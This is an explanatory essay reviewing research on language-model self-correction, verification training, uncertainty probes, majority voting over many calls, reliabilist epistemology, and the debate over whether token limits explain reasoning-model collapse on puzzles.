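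Reviewing only some answers might avoid the damage. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a review, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective review raised it to 86.0%. For another Qwen model, on the questions about cause, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective review produced none of that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show for every model that the classifier's training and test questions were separate.

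### Losing the ability to leave correct answers alone

To repair an error, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and write a better one. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, studied these abilities separately in eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion weights. In their method, the model writes its reasoning one complete step at a time. If a check finds the answer wrong, the model identifies the first faulty step, and the software goes back to just before that step and lets the model continue from there.

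When answers were checked against an answer key, this method raised accuracy by 20% to 40% over ordinary chains of thought. Models were fairly good at finding their mistakes once they knew that one existed. When their reasoning was divided into separate steps, they went back far enough to remove the first error in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary running text. Three stronger models located the first error for this comparison, but all three agreed only about half the time. Going back far enough made a successful repair two to four times as likely.

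The gains disappeared when the models had to judge for themselves whether an answer was wrong. On average, they flagged 68% of wrong answers and accepted 67% of right ones. The full process, with repairs, spoiled 10.9% of initially right answers and fixed only 6.2% of initially wrong ones. By the break-even formula, a process with those rates raises accuracy only for a model that starts below about 36%. Collecting nine verdicts on each answer didn't solve the problem. The process spoiled 21.4% and fixed 8.1% when one adverse verdict was enough to trigger a repair, and spoiled 6.0% and fixed 3.5% when all nine had to agree.

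Further rounds made the results worse. The models flagged more of the wrong answers but accepted fewer and fewer of the right ones, so correct answers kept being revised until they became wrong. Part of the decline in acceptance may be a selection effect, because a right answer still under review in the third round is one the model has already wrongly rejected and is likely to reject again.

Samanta and colleagues had the software restore the original answer when the process ran out of rounds, or when a model declared an answer wrong but could not find a faulty step. Both endings had been especially destructive. With this rule, the process gained accuracy at nearly every round. This happened because the software stopped acting on the models' least reliable verdicts, not because the models became better at checking.

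### Whether stronger models correct themselves less

Weak self-correction may not go away as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), three models each attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and then reviewed the solutions they had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5, at 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku, at 70%, corrected 29.1%.

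Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and proposes that strong models make deeper errors. A model can easily find a slip in arithmetic on a second reading, but if it has misunderstood the problem, it will probably misunderstand it again. According to Li, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were in calculation, while 77% of DeepSeek's were in the logic or in how it set up the problem.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five of them. At the other models' rates it would have corrected eight or nine, so the paradox rests on a difference of three or four problems. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other rates. The classification of errors is weaker evidence still, because the models classified their own. DeepSeek's percentages (44, 33 and 22) match four, three and two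 errors out of nine, and no number of errors out of 30 rounds to 44%, so the sample was probably tiny.

Li's experiment also covered only wrong answers, so it measures $f$ but not $s$. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but a model that rejected every solution would have scored 100%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% and still corrected 29%. Much of that correction hardly counts as an audit, because the model must have solved the problem again without recognising that its first solution was wrong.

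The table of newer models offers some support for Li's idea, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed a smaller share of its errors on BBEH than weaker models did on other tests. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and because a strong model's remaining errors are on the hardest questions, which any model would struggle to correct on a second try.

### Checking inside the chain of thought

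Reasoning models often write remarks such as "wait" and "let me double-check" in their chains of thought without being asked, then do more work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied whether this further work changes anything. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to mark each point where a chain reached a possible answer. They called everything after the first possible answer "reflection".

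Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another equally correct one. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Many first answers were right, and a good check should confirm those, so a high rate of confirmation isn't a fault in itself. The change in accuracy is a better measure of whether reflection helps. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These gains were small but positive for all eight models, unlike the results of the forced reviews of 2023.

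Kang and colleagues count corrections only after the chain contains a complete answer. If a model abandons a bad approach before then, their method credits that correction to the first answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) examines corrections anywhere in the chain. It separates reactive correction, which follows a visible problem such as a contradiction, from proactive correction, in which the model revisits a step without one. Ordinary language models showed almost no proactive correction, while four reasoning models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families showed it consistently. The count includes only chains that went wrong, recovered and ended correctly, so it shows that such recoveries happen but not how often a model needlessly questions a correct step.

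Kang and colleagues found that training on chains with more reflection mainly improved models' first answers. They cut chains off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two small models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest version were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and better corrections for 0.3. They suggest that the longer chains showed the models more ways to solve each problem.

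These results help explain why asking a reasoning model to review its answer again adds little. The model has often done some checking before it gives its first visible answer, so the remaining errors are ones its own checks missed.

### Training a model to verify

Self-audit might be weak because developers seldom train for it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using three small Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion weights. They rewarded one version of each model for solving mathematics problems, and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The second version trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that it couldn't do well by approving everything.

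Training the two smaller models to solve problems did little to improve their checking. When judging solutions written by a different model, the smallest scored 45.6% before training, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to verify. The middle model got worse at judging after training to solve. But the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64.5% to 68.8% after training to solve, close to the 69.5% it reached after training to verify. Larger models may therefore gain more checking ability from training to solve, though the evidence for this comes from only one model.

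Training to verify did improve solving. Averaged over six sets of competition and university-level problems, accuracy was about the same as after training to solve:

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
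| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained to verify needed fewer tokens, and the largest needed only about a quarter as many. Chen and colleagues think that these models check when a step is likely to be wrong and skip pointless double-checking. To test this, they had the models continue chains of thought that contained deliberate mistakes. The version trained to verify recovered much more often than the version trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best overall accuracy, averaging 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%.

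These models are small, and the problems are all mathematical, so a program could mark both the solutions and the verdicts. Marking readings of clause 14 this way would be much harder. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that language models can learn to check themselves. The poor results from prompted reviews may therefore be partly due to what developers have chosen to reward.

### Internal signals of uncertainty

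While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer will be correct. They usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

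*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such probes worked well on the intermediate answers of six reasoning models. All of them scored above 0.7, and one scored above 0.9 on hard competition problems. The signal was much weaker in an ordinary model built on the same base model as one of the reasoning models, so training on long chains of thought probably strengthens it. However, the reasoning models made poor use of the signal, continuing to reason after reaching answers that the probe, reading their hidden states, rated as likely to be correct. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's rating was high enough reduced token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy.

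*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a probe on two Qwen3 reasoning models. A classifier that used only features of the written text, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.77 to 0.78. Much of what the probe detected could therefore be detected from the text alone. The probe did worst when a single step had ruined an otherwise promising chain, which is when a warning would be most useful. In the larger model, it still rated the final answer as probably right in 81% of these cases. No single probe tested located that step better than a rule based only on the length of the chain.

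Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a small model that runs its layers several times for each token. The probe reached 0.758 on logic puzzles using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared. Some of this reflected the difficulty of the question, but the probe still scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time. Kirin stresses that a probe reads the model from outside, and that the experiments don't show the model using the information. Withholding doubtful answers based on the probe improved accuracy on the rest, but every attempt to use the probe to make the model generate better answers failed.

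If a model did use such a signal, its stated confidence should drop when it makes a mistake. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open models state their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each failed solution, and agreed with a human on 28 of the 30 solutions checked. At that error, average stated confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. It fell by ten points or more in 9% of cases for one model and in less than 2% for the others. Stated confidence distinguished faulty steps from sound ones with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

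Theron then changed the stated confidence by hand and let the models continue. At the faulty step, changing it to 10% led to a correct final answer more often than changing it to 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The models could therefore act on doubt when someone else supplied it. But the same 10% after a sound step made them abandon good reasoning and lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. Doubt has to be added at the right step to be useful, because adding it everywhere raises $f$ but lowers $s$, as pressure to switch did in the prompted reviews.

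None of Theron's four models is a leading model, and none has the long reasoning training that strengthened the signal in other experiments. Rabanser and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in much stronger agents, which estimated their overall success rate well but often couldn't tell which runs had failed. Tang (2026) found in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* that models also overestimated how well their code had followed the instructions.

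### How much of the premise survives

Language models can sometimes check their own work. Some correct most of their errors on problems whose answers are easy to check, reasoning models correct mistakes in their reasoning before they answer, and training on verification makes small models better at both checking and solving. But models often fail to notice their errors, and many reject enough correct answers that reviewing every answer does more harm than good. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most accurate model on BBEH, avoided this harm but left nine in ten of its errors on the open questions uncorrected.

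Whether it helps the manager to have the chatbot check its answer depends on what went wrong. If the chatbot overlooked the annex, the error is easy to check, because the restriction is in the text and the chatbot may well find it on rereading. If it read the annex but misjudged how a court would apply it, checking the answer takes the same legal judgment as producing it, so the chatbot is likely to confirm its mistake.

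## Whether reliability requires self-audit

The argument that a language model must audit itself to be reliable has three premises:

1. Language models make errors.
2. A system whose errors go uncorrected is unreliable.
3. Only self-audit corrects a language model's errors.

If all three are true, a model that can't audit itself can't be reliable. Since many models correct themselves poorly, this conclusion would apply to many of those in use today.

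### Systems that check nothing

Every language model makes errors on some tasks, but reliability concerns a stated range of tasks, so the argument depends on errors within that range. A mercury thermometer is reliable even though it never checks its readings. Beddor (2026) describes this reliability in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*: the thermometer reads 98 when it is 98 degrees outside, and would not read 98 if the temperature were different. It works because mercury expands evenly with heat and the maker put the marks in the right places. The thermometer fails at about −39°C, when mercury freezes, but within its range it makes no errors for an audit to correct.

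On a narrow range of questions, a language model could in principle be reliable without auditing itself, as a thermometer is. People understand why a thermometer works, whereas nobody can inspect a model's weights and conclude that it will never misread a termination clause. That difference affects people's grounds for trusting the model, but not how often the model is right.

Whether uncorrected errors make a system unreliable depends on how many errors the standard allows. A strict standard allows none, but philosophers who study reliable ways of forming beliefs usually ask for less. Alvin Goldman, who developed the best-known theory of this kind in 1979, required a share of true beliefs well above one half but not necessarily 100%, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). A model that is right 99% of the time meets Goldman's standard on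 single questions. On a task with 100 steps, each depending on the one before, the same model would finish without an error only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$).

### Being reliable and having grounds for reliance

Goldman's process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Perception and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to false ones. Many earlier philosophers had based justification on what a person can find by reflection. For Goldman, people can be justified in believing what they see even if they cannot prove that their eyesight is reliable.

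Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, yet most people feel he isn't justified in holding it.

Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by consulting mental lists of processes with good and bad track records. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the bad list, so people call Norman's belief unjustified even when the story stipulates that his power works. Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief not based on inference must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. Norman's power seems to have no such origin, so his belief does not meet the condition.

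These replies disagree about justification, but all sides accept that Norman's power is reliable. Norman lacks a reason to rely on it. A manager who asks a chatbot about clause 14 may be in the same position. Even if the chatbot were right about every such clause, a manager who didn't know its record would have no grounds for acting on its answer.

Self-audit alone would not supply those grounds. If Norman had a second clairvoyant feeling that confirmed the first, he would be no better off without evidence about the second feeling. Likewise, a chatbot's statement that it has double-checked is worth something only if someone has measured how often its checks are right.

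The evidence has to come from elsewhere. Beddor points out that whether a process is reliable usually depends on facts about the world, which nobody can settle from an armchair, but that people can learn it from a remembered track record. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, considered computer simulations whose workings no person can follow in full, and named four sources of trust:

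- verification and validation
- tests of robustness
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the knowledge of experts

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this approach to algorithms in general and argues that such outside indicators can justify an output without exposing the algorithm's internal mechanism. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the approach to people working with AI and calls the resulting reasons defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn them.

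For the manager, validation would mean trying the chatbot on contracts whose correct readings a lawyer has already settled. A robustness test would reword the question or move the annex. The number of contracts matters. If a chatbot gets $n$ randomly chosen contracts right without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 correct readings support a claim of less than 1% error, and a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000.

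The contracts must also resemble the ones the manager will ask about. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem. The process behind a belief about a dog outside the window could be described as vision, as vision of an animal in good light, or as something narrower, and each description may have a different success rate. Similarly, a chatbot could have an excellent record on contracts overall but a terrible one on contracts with an annex. The manager needs the record for the narrower class, and will probably have far fewer examples of it.

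### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the claim that only self-audit corrects errors. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Researchers dispute what the puzzle reveals about reasoning, but here it was a test of following instructions. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves.

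The researchers split the task so that each call to the model covered a single move. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it where it was.

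For each move the software collected several answers and counted identical ones as votes for the same candidate. It accepted a candidate once it led every other by $k$ votes. Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes go to the same rival. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and the original is more likely by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$. As this factor is the same for every sequence, it gives the odds that the right answer wins. The probability is therefore

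$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A run of $s$ steps is perfect only if the right answer wins every time, so its probability is this number raised to the power $s$. For a model that gets 99% of steps right, over 1,048,575 steps, the results are:

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance of error per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | effectively zero |
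| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | effectively zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times longer needs a lead only one vote larger. Each step takes an average of about $k/(2p-1)$ votes, which is 4.1 for $k=4$, or about four times as much computation as asking once.

In the third part of the method, the software discarded suspicious answers before counting votes, meaning any that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were often confused. In one, the model misread which disk was on top, found three legal moves when the strategy should have left only one, and went back and forth until it ran out of tokens. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with something like one in a thousand shorter answers.

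Meyerson and colleagues ran the full task with GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, and required a lead of three votes. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Such a run has a 99.9% chance of success under the formula if the error rate is one in a thousand. They had also tested more expensive reasoning models, but those did not reduce errors enough to justify the cost.

The model never reviewed an answer. The software compared answers without any information about the puzzle's rules, and its filter checked only length and format. The errors still disappeared, so they can be corrected without self-audit.

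### What voting needs

People supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Much office work has no strategy known to be correct. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini divide up multiplication problems itself and vote on the divisions as well as the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This partly removes the need for a person to define the steps, although the steps of multiplication are well known.

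Voting also needs answers that software can compare. Two calls that each produce one move will usually match exactly. If each call produced 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, so getting two correct answers that match would take a very large number of calls. A manager can count yes and no answers about clause 14, but ten letters of advice will all differ, and someone must decide which ones give the same advice.

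The most serious limit is that the formula favours the right answer only when $p$ is above one half. In the contract example, the chatbot says yes with probability 0.7. If yes is correct, requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a right answer to 93%, and a lead of five raises it to almost 99%. If no is correct, the same leads lower the chance of a right answer from 30% to 7% and about 1%. The chatbot becomes far more consistent in both cases, and the manager can't tell from the votes which case applies.

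Voting therefore corrects random errors, which vary from one attempt to the next, and entrenches systematic ones. Meyerson and colleagues found a mild case of systematic error at move 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one. These answers contained the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so the software counted them as separate candidates. This split the wrong vote, which must have helped the right answer win. In extra samples drawn afterwards, the right answer pulled further ahead, so the model was right more often than wrong even on this move.

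*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that involves swapping two blocks of $n$ pieces along a row by slides and jumps, in $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. The models received the strategy and made one move per call. The error rate was near zero on most moves but above 50% on a few. Each call included only the current position, so later calls could not undo a wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé call this a no-recovery bottleneck.

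GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 pieces a side, which takes 288 moves, in 96% of runs under a voting rule that required a three-vote lead. It never solved the version with 15 a side, which takes only 255 moves. It failed because it consistently misjudged some positions in the shorter puzzle, not because of the puzzle's length. More votes would only have confirmed the misjudgements.

The remedy was to restore some of the model's context. If several isolated answers disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, and the software takes its votes from those predictions. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can detect and fix in the same response. GPT-5.2 then solved the 15-piece puzzle every time. For o4-mini, an older reasoning model, the success rate with 13 pieces a side rose from zero to 76%.

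This result somewhat supports the case for self-audit, since the model seems to have corrected errors that voting could not. But the software runs the longer predictions only when the isolated answers disagree, so a model that made the same wrong move every time would never trigger them.

### Errors that runs and models share

How much voting would help in ordinary use depends on how often a model's errors are systematic. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra's failed families contained on average between four and five wrong answers out of sixteen. The published averages don't show whether each of the four prompts in a family fails occasionally, in which case a vote would correct nearly all of the errors, or one prompt fails every time, in which case a vote would correct none.

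Meyerson and colleagues tested for shared errors by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. The two runs had no errors in common. This rules out a strong tendency to fail on the same moves, but a sample of 10,000 can miss rare shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong at most once or twice over the full million moves, but this happened much more often. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them with software removed many of these shared errors.

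Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different moves in Checkers Jumping, which suggests that using different models could help avoid shared errors. The evidence from questions of knowledge is less encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company.

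Models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a defect. Some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. A mistake in the answer key also produces agreement, because accurate models will all give the true answer and be marked wrong. This could partly explain why the more accurate models agreed more. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%.

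In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the manager's problem, giving 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models at temperature 0 without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They conclude that majority voting does not help.

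That conclusion is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75%, the majority vote scored almost ten points higher, and only four models beat the vote. Shared errors still lowered the vote's accuracy considerably. If 15 models with this average accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. Some of the shared errors occurred because a few of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models never received.

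Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. The figure does not support this, because each question had four options, and if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Shared errors become more dangerous when developers use a vote to train a model, as some methods do when no answer key exists. The model answers a problem many times, the software treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards the attempts that match it. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong.

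Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem whose solution is 12. Two are 15, one is 12, and the other seven are all different and wrong. The software adopts 15 because it is the most common answer, but it still marks seven of the ten correctly, because it rejects the seven other wrong answers. Training then makes 15 more common. Once all ten answers are 15, every mark is wrong, and there is no disagreement left to learn from. With a small Qwen3 model, the share of correct marks fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the share of problems where the most common answer was right stayed around 70%.

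*CoVerRL* addresses this by training the same model to judge solutions as well as write them, and by dropping problems on which the model rejects the majority's reasoning. The majority was then right on 88% of the problems that remained late in training, up from 75%. Accuracy across four tests was about five points higher than with voting alone. The judge learned only from the majority's answers, so the process used no outside information. As with the lookahead in Checkers Jumping, a form of self-audit corrected errors that a vote could not.

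### Checks from outside the model

A check that doesn't depend on the model can catch errors that the model makes every time. For example, a model can write a spreadsheet formula without computing it, so it may not notice that the formula gives the wrong value, but any spreadsheet program can compute it.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, measured the effect of such a check in a commercial agent on 400 spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 edited the workbook, LibreOffice recalculated it, and a small model trained for the purpose compared the results with the task instructions. If it reported a problem, Claude tried to fix it. The whole agent scored 91.25%, against 80.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Only 1.5 of those 11 percentage points, or six tasks, came from the recalculation check. Better instructions and surrounding software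 accounted for the rest.

The check examined 397 workbooks, 40 of which were wrong. It flagged eight of the 40, and Claude repaired six, or 15% of the wrong workbooks. The check flagged none of the 357 correct workbooks, so Claude didn't spoil any of them, whereas many models spoil some right answers when they review their own work.

The check still missed 32 errors. An outside source of truth helps only with the part of the task it covers. Here, recalculation showed what value a formula gave, but the small model still had to judge whether that value was what the user had asked for.

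Dastidar also had Claude itself, instead of the small model, compare the recalculated values with the instructions, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar concludes that a check works best when the checker did not produce the work. The evidence is weak because it comes from single runs and a difference of four tasks. The small model was also specially trained, and Dastidar did not test an independent general-purpose model, so training may explain the difference as well as independence does. The configuration without recalculation already included some self-validation by the model, which could have contributed to the larger share of the gain. Dastidar also runs the company that sells the agent, but is unusually open in the paper about failed runs and an earlier error in its figures.

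A second language model is a less independent check than a spreadsheet program. Kim and colleagues had language models mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

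### The model and the system around it

A system can be more or less reliable than the model it contains, so claims about the reliability of one do not carry over to the other. GPT-4.1 mini would almost certainly have failed the million-move puzzle if the software had accepted its first answer each time, but the system built around it made no errors. Conversely, a model that reads every contract correctly will give bad advice if the chat product drops the annex before the model sees it.

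Someone who believes that reliability requires self-audit could answer that the voting system did audit itself, since it detected and removed errors without learning anything new about the puzzle. This is a fair description, but it changes the argument from the original conclusion, which was that a *model* without self-audit can't be reliable. A system can now count as self-auditing even if its model never reviews anything. Even this wider meaning of self-audit doesn't cover LibreOffice or a lawyer who reads the contract. That leaves the much weaker premise that if a model makes errors, something has to correct them before the system as a whole can be reliable.

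Self-audit may sometimes be the only check available. A person using a chatbot alone, on a question that no program can check, has no voting software and perhaps no expert to ask. The manager is better placed, because answers about clause 14 are easy to count and a lawyer can be consulted. If the chatbot's errors are random, asking it ten times and taking the majority answer will remove most of them with little effort. If it consistently overlooks annexes, all ten answers will give the same wrong reading, and a second chatbot may well give it too, so the manager needs someone to read the annex.

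## Token limits

People who blame token limits for a chatbot's inconsistency can mean several things. The software may have cut off part of the contract or of the reply. The annex may have been in the context window, but with so much other text that the model used it poorly. The model may have written too little reasoning to reach the annex. Or a wrong answer about clause 14 earlier in the conversation may have made the next answer more likely to be wrong.

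Strictly, only cut-off text involves a token limit. The other explanations concern how well a model uses the tokens it has. A bigger window or a higher output limit fixes cut-off text, but it won't make a model reason for longer or ignore an earlier mistake. The manager's contract fits easily in a million-token window, so cut-off text probably didn't cause the seven-to-three split unless the chat product dropped or summarised part of the contract.

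### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A well-known dispute in 2025 was about whether reasoning models had failed at reasoning or had merely run out of output tokens. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size: Towers of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

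Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew, even though most of their token allowance was unused. Giving them the solution algorithm for Towers of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping barely changed the size at which their accuracy collapsed. The researchers suggested that current models may be meeting fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

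Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and long Towers of Hanoi solutions would not fit in the output limit. The shortest solution with $N$ disks takes $2^N-1$ moves, and Lawsen measured about ten tokens per move, so the list of moves alone needs roughly

$$10\,(2^N-1)$$

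tokens. Against a limit of 64,000, that gives:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

Lawsen is right that no model could have written out the answer for 13 or more disks. But the models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes up a twenty-fifth of the token limit. The prompt also required models to include the full list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, which uses more tokens. Even so, ten copies of the eight-disk solution would take only 25,500 tokens.

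The first version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models rewrote the whole list at every step. That would use about $5\times(2^N)^2$ tokens for $N$ disks and exceed the limit at seven disks, almost exactly where the collapse began. Readers pointed out that models don't write this way, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In the corrected reply, he accepts that most models collapsed well short of the limit and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long.

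In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models went wrong far too early for token limits to explain the errors. A model that stops on purpose should get the moves right until it stops, but with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, some 400 tokens into the list. With ten disks, it came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves.

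They also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0 to test whether the randomness of sampling caused the collapse. It then failed completely at eight disks, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of attempts. (If there were 25 or fewer attempts, that must be two out of 11 or four out of 22.) In Blocks World, sampling delayed the collapse from four blocks to 30. So randomness was not the cause, and if anything it helped the model escape its most likely mistakes.

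Lawsen was right about River Crossing. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and the original paper had counted every such attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, along with Towers of Hanoi above 12 disks. They added that models had mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen also reported that several models, when asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, with very high accuracy over a small number of trials. This shows that the models could produce the procedure, but not that they could carry it out, and the program is a textbook exercise that probably appears many times in their training text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes planning from execution.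 It concludes that the models in Apple's experiment failed at execution, because they followed a correct plan for many moves before making a mistake.

### Dividing the puzzle into parts

If output length caused the collapse, asking for a few moves at a time should prevent it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Towers of Hanoi. Each request gave the model the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next request started from the resulting position. In ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output length alone does not explain its failures.

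Neither dividing the task, as tried with Gemini, nor supplying an algorithm, as tried with the models Apple tested, helped on its own, but doing both works very well. GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, solved the 20-disk puzzle when each call gave it a strategy and asked for a single move. Voting removed its occasional errors. The eight-disk puzzle takes only 255 moves and would hardly have needed voting. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, all 255 are right about 77% of the time without it.

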